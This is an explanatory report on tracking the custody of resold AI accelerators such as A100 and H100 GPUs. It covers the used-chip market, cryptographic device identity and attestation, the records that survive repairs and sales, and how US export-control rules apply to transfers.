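# Chain of custody for AI accelerators that are resold or repurposed

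## Why the history of a used accelerator matters

An accelerator is a processor built to do the large amounts of arithmetic that AI requires. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, and researchers later found that they were well suited to training neural networks. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do similar work with a different design. AI companies connect thousands of these chips together, and after some years they want newer ones. Most of the old chips still work, so their owners sell them, lease them out or move them to lighter duties.

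Where AI chips go has become a policy question. Compute governance means governing AI by controlling who may have the hardware it runs on, where, and for what purpose. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons for working through hardware. First, large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in buildings that use a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. Second, whoever has the chips can stop others from using them, which is impossible with a published algorithm. Third, anyone can count chips and measure their performance. Fourth, very few companies make them. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design, TSMC of Taiwan manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML built.

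The advantage that resale weakens most is having few suppliers. A government that wants to know who received new Nvidia chips can ask Nvidia and a limited number of server makers. For used chips, it would have to ask brokers, leasing companies and individuals who trade on eBay. Resale also transfers the power to exclude other users. As Sastry and colleagues point out, whoever possesses an accelerator can stop everyone else from using it, most crudely by disconnecting the network or the power. In practice, a rule about who may use accelerators therefore depends on knowing who has them.

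An accelerator's chain of custody is an unbroken record of who was responsible for the device at each moment. The term is familiar from criminal evidence, where police officers log each person who handles a seized knife so that a court can trust it is the one from the scene. Device history is a broader term that covers all records, on the device or outside it, of who held an accelerator, where it was and how it was used. A custody gap is a period for which no reliable record shows who held the device. Nobody can rule out wrongdoing during a gap, though the gap itself doesn't prove any. Good records from later years don't repair the gap, because they only show where the device went afterwards.

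### Five ways an accelerator changes hands

Three roles matter in any transfer. The legal owner has title to the chip. The operator administers the machine, installs its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware) and decides whose work runs on it. The physical holder houses it. One company often fills all three roles, so it is easy to forget that different parties can fill them.

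| Transfer | Legal owner | Operator | Physical holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Changes | Usually changes | Usually changes |
| Lease | Stays the same | Changes to the lessee | Usually changes |
| Return for repair | Stays the same, unless the repairer keeps the chip and sends another | Normal operation stops; the repairer may run tests | Changes, and changes back if the same chip returns |
| Redeployment inside a company | Usually stays the same | May change from one team to another | Same company, perhaps a different site |
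| Change of cloud tenant | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

An accelerator's legal owner, operator and physical holder do not always change together. A company can sell its accelerators to a finance firm and lease them back the same day, which changes the legal owner without moving the hardware. A company that keeps its machines in a rented hall can sell them to a neighboring tenant, in which case the owner and operator change but the firm running the building remains the physical holder.

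Even a minor repair can make a chip hard to track. If the manufacturer sends a replacement and keeps the faulty unit, the customer's inventory shows one chip leaving without a sale and another arriving without a purchase. The faulty unit may later be repaired and supplied to a customer who doesn't know who first owned it. Redeployment leaves even fewer records for outsiders to check. A company that moves a rack between its own sites writes no invoice, and it files no customs declaration unless the rack crosses a border.

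A change of cloud tenant differs from the other cases because none of the three roles changes hands, though the use of the chip may change completely. It is also the most common case. Sastry and colleagues describe renting from a cloud provider as the more common way to get AI computing power. Only the provider knows which customer had which chip in which week, and providers keep such information for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these billing records, which cover chip-hours and types of accelerator, as a form of monitoring that regulators could use today, although each provider's records cover only its own machines. A provider that sells the hardware is not obliged to pass on its billing records.

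### The used market in 2026

In late October 2026 an American reseller, Core 4 Solutions, offered 300 racks of second-hand computing equipment on eBay for 59.7 million dollars. According to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*, each rack had four compute nodes, and each node had eight Nvidia A100 accelerators with 40 GB of memory apiece. That makes 9,600 accelerators, alongside 4,200 AMD server processors. The A100 dates from 2020. Tom's Hardware roughly valued the main components at 28.1 million dollars, including about 24 million for the A100s at 2,500 dollars each. The asking price works out at about 6,200 dollars per A100, with the other equipment included.

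Soha's *Cụm máy tính AI gần 1.550 tỷ đồng được rao bán* reports that the seller closed the listing on 28 October because the goods were no longer available, but the page included no confirmation of a sale. No public evidence shows whether anyone paid the asking price of 59.7 million dollars or where the racks are now.

Their past is also unclear. According to Soha, the seller said that the racks came out of a large cloud environment and that the compute racks still worked. Clubic's *NVIDIA : un supercalculateur géant avec 9 600 GPU A100* describes the source as an unnamed hyperscaler, one of the companies that run the largest clouds, and adds that the seller accepted no returns. A Russian report, *Почти 10 000 ускорителей Nvidia, 4200 процессоров AMD* (2026), says it is unclear where the machine stood and how long it ran. Core 4 Solutions may well know, and may have told serious bidders in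 confidence. For everyone else, the machine, called the A100 cluster from here on, has a custody gap that could go back as far as 2020.

Large machines can keep their history when they are resold. When the US General Services Administration auctioned the Cheyenne supercomputer in 2024, bidders knew its name, its site and its dates of service. PC Gamer's *There's still time to bid on this decommissioned petaflop supercomputer* reports that it ran at the NCAR-Wyoming Supercomputing Center from January 2017 to December 2023. Cheyenne was an easy case because it was a scientific machine with ordinary processors, and its public owner had no customers' secrets to protect and no competitor to worry about.

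Nobody knows how many accelerators are resold each year, and most estimates come from parties with a commercial interest. Compute Exchange (2026) opened a marketplace for used GPUs in July and said in a press release that it had seen requests ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, but requests may not lead to sales. A reseller's article, Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), puts the value of GPUs displaced by upgrades in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion. This figure may be right, but no independent count supports it. The consultancy IntuitionLabs tried to compile used prices but could not retrieve eBay's data on completed sales, so it used asking prices from forums.

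Prices are a little better documented than volumes. According to Standard Mobile Company, used A100s trade at 2,800 to 4,500 dollars, compared with 10,000 to 15,000 new in 2023. According to September figures from the analytics firm Silicon Data, reported by MPAK (2026) in *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже*, the A100 was priced at about a quarter of its launch price. Both prices are fairly close to the 2,500 dollars that Tom's Hardware assumed for the eBay lot. On Silicon Data's figures, the newer H100 had lost less than half its launch price, and the B200, which is newer still, sold for 158% of its launch price. IntuitionLabs repeats an unverified estimate by Compute Exchange of 15,000 to 28,000 dollars for a used H100. This estimate does not independently confirm Silicon Data's figures, because the chief executive of Compute Exchange also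 founded Silicon Data.

Rents have probably risen too, though it is uncertain by how much, whereas rents for old computers normally fall. An hour on an H100 cost just under 2 dollars in January 2026 and close to 3 dollars by August, again according to Silicon Data's numbers, in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using a different supplier's data, found a smaller rise of 35% since January and found that A100 rents had also increased, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

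CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. This is the best evidence that old chips keep their value. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes that lasting value to power and cooling requirements. An air-cooled Nvidia system with A100s draws at most 6.5 kilowatts and fits in halls designed for about 20 kilowatts per rack. Nvidia's recent GB200 and GB300 racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling. An owner who doesn't rebuild an old hall can't install the new racks, and must either use old chips or leave the hall empty. CoreWeave's chief executive also said that prices for earlier generations are at or above where they stood years ago, but this is weaker evidence than the contract because his company rents them out.

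This fits badly with Standard Mobile Company's account of large cloud companies discarding clusters that are barely two years old. If an A100 still earns rent in its ninth year, many owners will keep theirs, and fewer will reach brokers than the brokers hope. Either way, someone would have to keep a longer history, because chips that stay pass through a long series of tenants, and chips that leave are valuable enough for someone to ship, repair and resell.

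### Root of trust, device identity key and attestation

Invoices and inventories identify a chip by its serial number, but anyone with a label printer can fake a serial number label. Chip makers have therefore built cryptographic identification into the hardware. Not every generation of accelerator offers its owner all the features described below.

The root of trust is the small protected part of a chip that holds its secret and checks its firmware before it runs. When the chip powers on, it first runs a short piece of code that nobody can change after manufacture. That code checks the digital signature on the next piece of firmware and starts it only if the signature is valid. Each piece then checks the next in the same way until the device is ready. If a previous owner has tampered with the firmware, a check fails. All of these checks depend on the first piece of code being sound. The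 chip must also refuse outdated firmware, because a version the manufacturer signed years ago still has a valid signature even if a flaw has since been found in it. Ansari reviews proposals for governance hardware that mention two open-source designs for a root of trust, OpenTitan and Caliptra.

A device identity key is a key pair unique to one chip. The secret half stays inside the chip, and the public half appears in a certificate that the manufacturer signs, typically at the factory. To check that a chip is genuine, someone sends it a number to sign and checks the result against the certificate. A counterfeit with a copied label fails this test. The certificate identifies the maker and the individual chip but not the owner, so it is useful across a resale because the key can stay the same while ownership records change. Someone still has to keep those records and note which key belongs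 to which serial number.

Attestation is a device's signed statement of its identity and current firmware. The checker first sends the device a random number, so that a cheat cannot replay an old answer. The root of trust computes a cryptographic hash of each piece of firmware it has loaded, and the device signs the hashes and the random number with its identity key or a key certified by the identity key. The checker then verifies the signature, traces the certificate back to the manufacturer, and compares the hashes with a list of approved firmware. This process doesn't show where the device has been, so two A100s with identical firmware could both pass even if one had spent three years in a university and the other had spent three years somewhere its export licence did not allow.

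### What the seller, the buyer and the regulator want

The seller wants every trace of past use removed. The machines in the A100 cluster came out of a cloud, so they may have held customers' data or the weights of somebody's model, and a competitor could learn something about the business from a log of how hard they ran. The buyer wants a device that is both clean and trustworthy, and these aims can conflict. A clean device has no old firmware or keys through which the former owner could still control the chip. But with no right of return, the buyer also wants to know how many hours each A100 has run and how many errors it has logged, and a thorough reset may erase those records. The regulator wants the record to continue. An official investigating a suspicious training run in 2028 may need to know which building a particular chip was in three years earlier, and who was running it.

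Part of this conflict can be resolved, because a seller can destroy a customer's files and still keep a chip's serial number. The conflict is hard to resolve when the same record is both evidence and a trade secret, as a detailed usage log is. The seller also bears the cost and risk of keeping records that benefit other people, so it has little reason to keep them once the hardware has shipped.

Regulators want to know a used accelerator's history because of four kinds of rule, some in force and some only proposed. A chip register, a database of individual accelerators with their holders and locations, goes out of date the first time a transfer goes unreported. Export conditions tie a chip to an approved holder, place or use, but the controls themselves provide no way to check this after the sale, as Ansari observes of the American rules. Location checks time a chip's signed replies to servers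 at known places, and they need a record of which chip should be replying and where it should be. Usage records let an inspector compare the computing a chip has done with what its operators declared, but only if someone knows which operator had the chip when.

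## Listing the records that belong to an accelerator

An accelerator's records are stored in the chip, on the circuit board around it, and in the server, and many are on other companies' computers. When the accelerator is sold, some records go with the hardware and others stay with the seller. In the table below, a reset means restarting the device or restoring its default settings. A repair can mean fixing a part or replacing it, and if a replaced part leaves the customer, the records stored on it go too.

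| Record | Where it is | Who can write or erase it | After a reset | After a repair | After a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | Sticker on the card or module | Anyone holding the part | Unchanged | Stays with the part | Survives unless somebody peels it off |
| Serial number readable by software | Permanent memory on the GPU's own board | Manufacturer | Unchanged | Stays with the part | Survives |
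| Fused secret and identity certificate | Secret in the chip; certificate on the device or in a database | The manufacturer usually burns the secret; the certificate's issuer signs and revokes it | Unchanged | Secret stays with the chip | Secret survives; certificate is useful only while its issuer supports it |
| Firmware measurements | Protected registers in the chip | The root of trust, at every start | Computed afresh | Computed afresh | Old values are gone unless somebody saved them |
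| Error and repair logs | Memory on the GPU's board; some repairs also in fuses | Driver and diagnostic tools; an administrator may be able to clear some counts | Lifetime records survive | Stay with the part | Survive, apart from anything the seller cleared |
| Usage counters | Mostly the driver and the operator's monitoring software | Operator | Saved copies survive | Saved copies survive | Stay with the seller |
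| Owner keys | Fuses or other protected storage, on chips that support them | Current owner, within limits the chip maker sets | Usually survive | Stay with the part that holds them | Survive until somebody removes them |
| Server management logs | The server's management controller | Server administrator | A GPU reset doesn't affect them | Stay with the server | Go with a whole server, if the seller doesn't wipe them |
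| Outside databases | Computers of makers, owners, cloud providers and authorities | Whoever keeps the database | Unaffected | Go out of date if nobody reports a swapped part | Stay with their keepers |

The table covers Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that chip makers can build into their own products. Other chips may differ. Owner keys are keys that an owner installs so that the device accepts only firmware and commands the owner has signed.

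### Serial numbers and logs

Every Nvidia GPU has a visible sticker with its serial number and a bar code (Nvidia, 2023). An administrator can also read the number without opening the server. Nvidia's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, accepts several identifiers for a GPU, including the board's serial number, a long identifier called a UUID, and the GPU's address on the server's PCI bus. Nvidia recommends the UUID or the bus address for consistent results. The bus address doesn't help track custody, because it belongs to a position in the server, and a replacement GPU in the same socket will probably get the same address.

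A serial number on a screen proves little to a buyer who doesn't trust the seller, because the seller's software displays it and whoever controls that software can make it show any number.

Error logs are harder to dispute. When a row of memory produces errors, an A100 or a newer Nvidia GPU can replace it with a spare row. According to Nvidia's *Row Remapping*, a GPU can make up to 512 of these replacements, and they last for the life of the GPU. Under Nvidia's *RMA Policy*, a GPU raises a failure flag if, for example, it needs another replacement in a memory bank that already has eight for uncorrectable errors. If Nvidia's diagnostic tool confirms the flag, the GPU qualifies for a warranty return. A buyer can therefore learn something about the condition of the memory from the number of replaced rows, which doesn't go down when the GPU restarts.

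These logs can also be unreliable. According to Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value*, one lifetime counter on the H100 could show 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 corrected errors until the owner updated the driver. Programs typically display this number, the largest a 64-bit counter can hold (2⁶⁴ − 1), when they misread −1 as a positive count. Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Handle the infoROM Error?* describes corruption in the infoROM, a small memory on the GPU's board that holds error records. The driver then stops relying on those records, and the GPU may keep using memory that it should have retired.

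Hours of use are harder to establish. An operator's monitoring software can save readings of how busy each GPU is, perhaps for years, but those files belong to the operator. It is unclear whether Nvidia's data-centre GPUs keep a lifetime total of hours used, like a car's odometer, that a later owner could read.

The server's management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the hardware, also keeps records. Dell's *PowerEdge* shows that a support log from one of its servers lists each GPU by slot, with its UUID and serial number. The log is good evidence of which GPU was in which slot on the day the log was collected. If the owner sells the GPUs but keeps the server, the controller and its log stay with the server.

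Outside databases, such as shipping lists, warranty claims, company inventories and cloud billing, hold nearly all the information about who has owned or used an accelerator and where it has been. The device can't supply this information itself. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) leaves it to the cloud operator to establish whether a machine came through the supply chain properly and whether it is in the expected data centre, because the operator controls purchasing and installation. Its customers can see little of either. The buyer of a used accelerator is in the same position, and the operator who knows the answers may no longer have any business with the chip.

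### How a chip derives its identity from a fused secret

A device identity key comes from a secret in the chip's fuses, which are bits that somebody can change once, from 0 to 1, and never change back. Nvidia publishes little about the inside of its own scheme. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification that an industry group maintains for the open design, gives the whole procedure. A Caliptra chip builds its identity as follows:

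1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns a random number, the seed, into the fuses in encrypted form.
2. Each time the chip powers on, its hardware decrypts the seed with a key built into the circuit. The result is the unique device secret, which software can't read.
3. The chip computes a key pair from that secret. This is the permanent device identity key, and it is the same at every start because the secret is the same. The hardware then wipes the secret from its working memory.
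4. The chip mixes in a second random number, which an owner may have burned into other fuses, and computes a local key pair. It signs a certificate for the local key with the permanent key.
5. The chip mixes the secret behind the local key with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the first piece of firmware that can change, with the chip's security state, and with a hash of the owner's public keys. From the result it computes another key pair, and it signs the certificate with the local key.
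6. That first firmware does the same for the main firmware, and hands over only the newest keys.

The fifth step is the one that ties identity to firmware. In outline, the calculation is

$$s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}\bigl(s_0,\ h(\text{firmware}) \,\|\, \text{security state} \,\|\, h(\text{owner keys})\bigr)$$

Here *s*₀ is the secret behind the local key, *h* is the hash, the double bar joins the inputs, and HMAC is a keyed hash that nobody can reverse. The security state includes whether the chip's debugging features are open. If any input changes, *s*₁ and the key pair derived from it change completely. A chip with altered firmware therefore never computes the approved firmware's key and can't sign with it. Someone who checks a signature follows the certificates from the main firmware's key to the permanent key, and then to whoever vouches for the chip.

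A custody register has to store the chip's permanent key, or the certificate for it. The keys at the end of the chain change with every firmware update, and also when a new owner installs different owner keys. If the register stored one of these instead, its record would no longer match the chip after the next update.

Even the permanent key can be erased. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the chip moves through a series of life stages and can't return to an earlier one. It can enter the last stage, Scrap, from any other stage without a password, and doing so erases the secrets in its fuses. This makes sense for a chip that is about to be destroyed, but the chip can then no longer prove which chip it was. An inspector who wants to confirm its destruction must therefore check its identity before it is scrapped or rely on the label.

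### Permanent and local identities

Caliptra takes the distinction between permanent and local keys from IEEE 802.1AR, a standard for device identity. The standard defines an initial device identifier (IDevID), which the manufacturer installs, and a locally significant device identifier (LDevID), which an owner can add and later replace. A company might use an LDevID to admit a machine to its own network and withdraw it when the machine leaves. The IDevID does not change, and in Caliptra its certificate expires on 31 December 9999.

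A chip's permanent identity can't be replaced, so a thief who copied its fused secret before delivery could impersonate the chip for the rest of its life. Caliptra counters this with field entropy, the second random number in the derivation. The owner burns it into blank fuses when the chip arrives, and after a restart the chip has a new local key that the thief can't compute. The owner records this key. CHIPS Alliance advises the owner to refuse any other local key for that chip from then on, even one with a valid signature from the permanent key, unless the chip is registered again.

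The specification allows only 32 bytes of blank fuses, in two slots, so a chip can take on a fresh local identity twice if each owner fills one slot. CHIPS Alliance does not generally expect a second-hand buyer to be able to fill both slots, or even one, and describes field entropy as mainly a feature for people who buy new parts. If the slots are already full, the chip still works, but the buyer inherits the seller's local identity.

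This partly conflicts with another passage in the same specification, which recommends renewable keys partly because they spare a new owner from keeping the previous owner's identity. That is true of keys that depend on firmware and owner keys, because a new owner can change both, but not of the local identity of a chip with no blank fuses left.

The inherited identity takes away the protection against a thief who read the fuses while the chip was with an earlier owner or in a repair shop, a case that CHIPS Alliance says field entropy does not cover. It can also create a risk for the seller, because Caliptra offers no general way to revoke the local certificate. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners either to keep a list of the certificates they accept or to revoke an authority higher up the chain. If a seller forgets to remove a sold chip from that list, the new owner's machine will still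 have valid credentials. The inherited identity does not hinder tracing, because the permanent key is a better identifier.

A buyer who burns new field entropy into a blank slot invalidates any ownership data on the device, according to CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification*. If the firmware doesn't renew that data during the same procedure, the device may stop working.

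### Who signs the identity certificate

A device identity key is only as trustworthy as the signature on its certificate. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and other engineers at Google and Microsoft, describes three ways to arrange that signature: one for chips sold on the open market, one for chips that a vendor builds to order, and one for chips that a company makes for its own use.

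A vendor that sells on the open market burns the secret and signs the certificate itself, leaving only the field entropy to the customer. A vendor that builds to order also burns the secret, but it sends the customer a certificate request (the chip's public key and a request for a signature). The customer signs when the chips arrive, so they leave the factory with a secret but no signed certificate. A company that makes chips for itself does every step on its own equipment, and may store the requests in a secure database to sign later.

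Suppose a cloud company orders 10,000 accelerators under the build-to-order arrangement, signs their certificates in 2027 and sells them in 2031. The buyer sends one of them a random number, and the chip signs it correctly. The certificate chain ends at the cloud company's own certificate authority, the system that holds its signing keys. To verify the chain, the buyer must get that authority's root certificate from the cloud company. The buyer may also have to ask for the chip's own certificate, since CHIPS Alliance lets manufacturers keep the signature in other storage on the chip or in an outside service. The buyer must also trust that nobody has used the signing keys to certify counterfeits, which is harder when the seller holds those keys.

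The buyer still depends on the cloud company after the sale. If the company shuts down its certificate authority or goes bankrupt, the buyer can no longer check whether a certificate is still valid. The company might also reasonably revoke the certificates of hardware it has sold, to keep old machines out of its own systems, but the chips would then fail the check for everyone who relies on those certificates.

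The buyer can set up its own certificate authority and sign the keys again. It can then recognise its own machines, but the new signature only shows that these are the chips that arrived, not that they are genuine. A signature from the vendor would be better evidence. The vendor handled every certificate request at the factory, so it could confirm the keys years later if it kept copies, though neither the specification nor the provisioning guide requires it to keep them.

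Nvidia's GPUs fit the open-market arrangement because Nvidia signs their certificates. Someone who buys a used H100 depends on Nvidia's certificate system and doesn't need the seller's. That makes these GPUs easier to resell with a provable identity than chips a cloud company made or ordered for itself. The cloud company could remove much of this difference by publishing its root certificate and keeping its revocation service running.

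### What an Nvidia attestation contains

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) worked out how the H100 performs attestation, partly by intercepting the messages between Nvidia's software and the GPU. Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into each chip during manufacture. The chip derives an attestation key from its fused secret and firmware measurements, much as Caliptra does, and signs that key's certificate with the device identity key.

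To check the GPU, a verifier first collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from Nvidia's driver, and replaces the root certificate with a trusted copy in case somebody has tampered with the driver. It asks Nvidia's servers whether any of the certificates have been revoked, and then requests the report. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration setting. It also contains a block of data that identifies the driver and the firmware. Nvidia publishes the approved hashes for each version.

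Nvidia's checking software reports its results as a list of claims. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 for a single GPU in version 3.0 of the format. More than half only record whether a check succeeded, such as whether the random number in the report matches the one the checker sent. The others cover the model, a unique device identifier, the firmware maker, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is on, and the certificate status. One optional claim lists the GPU's links to the NVSwitch chips that connect it to neighbouring GPUs.

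None of the 31 claims gives the accelerator's owner, operator, country, data centre, hours of use, earlier firmware or earlier tenants. Nvidia says only that attestation proves that the hardware is genuine and its firmware is authentic.

An attestation can still reflect a certificate revocation or a repair from a GPU's past. If Nvidia revokes a certificate, the claims include the revocation and a reason. On certain Hopper GPUs, Nvidia's diagnostic tool can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by burning fuses. Nvidia warned that this repair changes the hardware measurements in the attestation, and that drivers older than version r550.127.05 reject the repaired GPU as if somebody had tampered with it. Newer drivers accept it. The measurements don't show when the repair happened or who owned the GPU then.

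Support depends on the generation. The A100 belongs to Nvidia's Ampere generation, the H100 and H200 to Hopper, and the B200 to Blackwell. Nvidia's documents are slightly inconsistent about Ampere. The list of claims includes a check that the GPU is "either AMPERE or HOPPER", which suggests an A100 could pass. But according to Nvidia's *Groups*, the software that collects the evidence works with GPUs "starting in the Hopper generation". Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* add the B200.

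The mention of Ampere is probably left over from an experiment. Microsoft described the A100's Ampere Protected Memory as a step towards confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. According to a reply on Nvidia's developer forum, in *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, the feature was a proof of concept, and attestation was effectively limited to Hopper at the time. An anonymous forum reply is weak evidence alone, but it agrees with the software's documentation.

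An ordinary owner of an A100 has no supported way to run attestation on it, so a buyer of the accelerators in the A100 cluster would have to rely on their labels, serial numbers and error logs, and on the seller's paperwork. H100s do support attestation, but two H100s with different histories could both pass.

Even on an H100, the test takes some preparation. Gu and colleagues ran the checker inside a confidential virtual machine, which needs a suitable AMD or Intel processor. A broker who has loose H100 modules but no server to put them in can't test them.

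### A server with a replaced GPU and baseboard

For example, a server has eight H100 GPUs on a baseboard, a large circuit board that also holds the NVSwitch chips. The GPU in socket 5 fails and damages the baseboard. A technician fits a new baseboard, moves the seven good GPUs into the same sockets on it, and puts a replacement GPU in socket 5.

| Level | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
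| Chip | Fused secrets, device identity keys and UUIDs of seven GPUs | All of these for the GPU in socket 5 |
| Board | Labels, serial numbers and error logs of seven GPU modules | The same records for the module in socket 5; the baseboard's serial number and its NVSwitch chips |
| Server | Chassis serial number, management controller and its old logs | The list of installed parts |
| Rack | Asset tag and place in the data centre | Nothing, unless the owner's inventory goes down to individual parts |

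At chip level, a check of device identity keys identifies seven known GPUs and one unknown GPU. A careless checker might still mistake the seven for different chips. If the technician updates their firmware to suit the new baseboard, their attestation keys change, because those keys depend on the firmware. Only the underlying device identity keys then show that they are the same chips. Their links to the NVSwitch chips would also change, because the switches are new.

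Socket numbers can also cause errors to be attributed to the wrong GPU. Lenovo's *H100/H200 GPU problems* lists module IDs 1 to 8 for an eight-GPU server, each corresponding to a physical socket, so "GPU 5" identifies a socket rather than a particular GPU. If the GPU in that socket is replaced after memory errors, the old entries in the management log will seem to describe the healthy replacement unless the log also has serial numbers, as Dell's does. The problem is worse for someone who buys the failed GPU. Its own error log stays with it, but if a repairer puts it back on the market, nothing on the module connects it with the server where it failed.

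Other parts of the machine also have their own identities. In its switch systems, Nvidia gives separate keys and certificate chains to the management controller's firmware, a programmable chip and the processor's firmware. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how its newer network cards and NVLink switches can also attest. In the largest systems, a rack consists of compute trays, which hold the processors and GPUs, and switch trays, which connect them. The rack's identity is in effect a list of the identities inside it, which somebody has to keep up to date.

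Engineers are working on ways to check several parts together. Xia and Yu (2026) propose a common format for attesting an Intel-based confidential virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. A joint result holds only for the moment of the check, so the owner of the repaired server would have to repeat the check after the technician left. The new result would confirm that the parts now in the machine are genuine and in an approved state, but it wouldn't show that one of them had just been installed.

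Accountants and customs officers usually identify a server by its chassis number, which the repair didn't change. A buyer who does the same in 2029 would find a continuous record for one server since 2024, but the replacement in socket 5 may be a refurbished GPU that spent half of that time in another company's data centre, or in another country.

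## Checking that a transfer is allowed

The refurbished GPU in socket 5 may have crossed several borders on its way to the repaired server. American export law probably applied at each crossing, even if TSMC made the chip in Taiwan and neither the seller nor the buyer was American.

The main body of that law is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The regulations extend to advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Such a chip stays under the regulations even after a foreign company builds it into its own board or server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A reseller also has to follow local law, which can change quickly. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose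 their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Export, re-export and in-country transfer

The EAR defines an export as a shipment out of the United States and a re-export as a shipment from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) is a change in who uses an item, or what they use it for, within a single foreign country.

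None of these definitions depends on a sale. A company that moves its own rack from Frankfurt to Kuala Lumpur is re-exporting it, even though the owner hasn't changed. An American repair company that sends a repaired chip back to its foreign owner is exporting it. A Singaporean company that sells its accelerators to a finance firm and leases them back probably makes no transfer, because the user and the use stay the same. A sale between two American companies also falls outside all three terms if the hardware stays in the country. A chip can therefore pass through five American brokers without any export paperwork, and a sixth who ships it abroad then has to find out where it has been.

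Whether a movement needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the user and the use. The chip's age makes no difference. The EAR sort AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is, in outline:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are in the most tightly controlled class. The A100 exceeds that threshold by only 4%, and a worn A100 from 2020 needs the same permission as a new one.

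Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries for which advanced chips already needed a licence before November 2026. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo needed a licence wherever they were. On 19 November BIS extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers smuggling likely. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies.

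Here is how these rules would apply to the A100 cluster in December 2026:

| What happens to the A100s | Term in the EAR | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| An American company installs them in Texas | None | No |
| A German company ships them from the US to Frankfurt | Export | Not for the destination alone |
| The German company sells them to a Malaysian company and ships them there | Re-export | Yes |
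| The Malaysian company sells them to a neighbour | Transfer (in-country) | Yes |
| An American company takes them to its own data centre in Malaysia | Export | No, if the exporter files monthly reports |
| A Chinese company buys them from the US | Export | Yes |

The answers may not hold if anyone in the transaction has a Chinese parent company or Chinese cloud customers. Either can make a licence necessary, even when the accelerators are in Frankfurt.

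### Whether a licence binds the second buyer

A licence authorises a particular transaction between named parties. Under the EAR, the licence holder must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them. Someone who later buys the chips isn't one of those parties, so neither the permission nor its conditions automatically pass to them. If a Malaysian university received H100s under a licence and wants to sell them to a Malaysian start-up, the sale is an in-country transfer and needs its own authorisation.

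Exporters of controlled chips normally have to print a destination control statement on the invoice. Under the standard wording, the recipient may not resell the goods or send them to another country without US government approval or some other legal authority. The second buyer should have had at least this warning, but a seller can leave the invoice out of the file.

The EAR also contain a broader provision, General Prohibition Ten, which forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service an item while knowing that an export violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. This provision should worry buyers of used accelerators most, because somebody else's violation can make their own purchase a violation too. A custody gap doesn't amount to knowledge, but the EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, which an official can infer from a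 person's deliberate failure to look. A broker who deliberately asks no questions about a suspiciously cheap lot therefore has a weak defence.

### What the January and November rules add

In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and less powerful chips meet these limits, and an A100 with 40 GB of memory is far below both.

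The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) keeps the presumption of refusal for re-exports and in-country transfers. A dealer in Texas can therefore ask BIS to consider a sale of A100s to Shanghai on its merits, but a dealer in Frankfurt should expect a refusal for the same sale. A Chinese cloud company that bought H200s under a licence should also expect a refusal if it applies to resell them to another company in China.

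Even the Texan dealer would find it hard to apply. The applicant must report how many units of the model have gone to US customers for use in the United States. It must also show that the model's total computing power exported to China is at most half of the total shipped to American users. Nvidia knows these figures for its own sales, but a second-hand dealer normally doesn't.

The January rule also requires an independent American laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory confirms the chips' performance and may test only a sample it selects. This would catch an exporter passing off a faster chip as a slower one, but it doesn't give BIS a list of the individual chips exported. The applicant must also describe the recipient's physical security and its checks on remote customers. None of the certifications deals with a later sale of the chips, although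 a recipient that rents out computing power must not, without permission, pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users.

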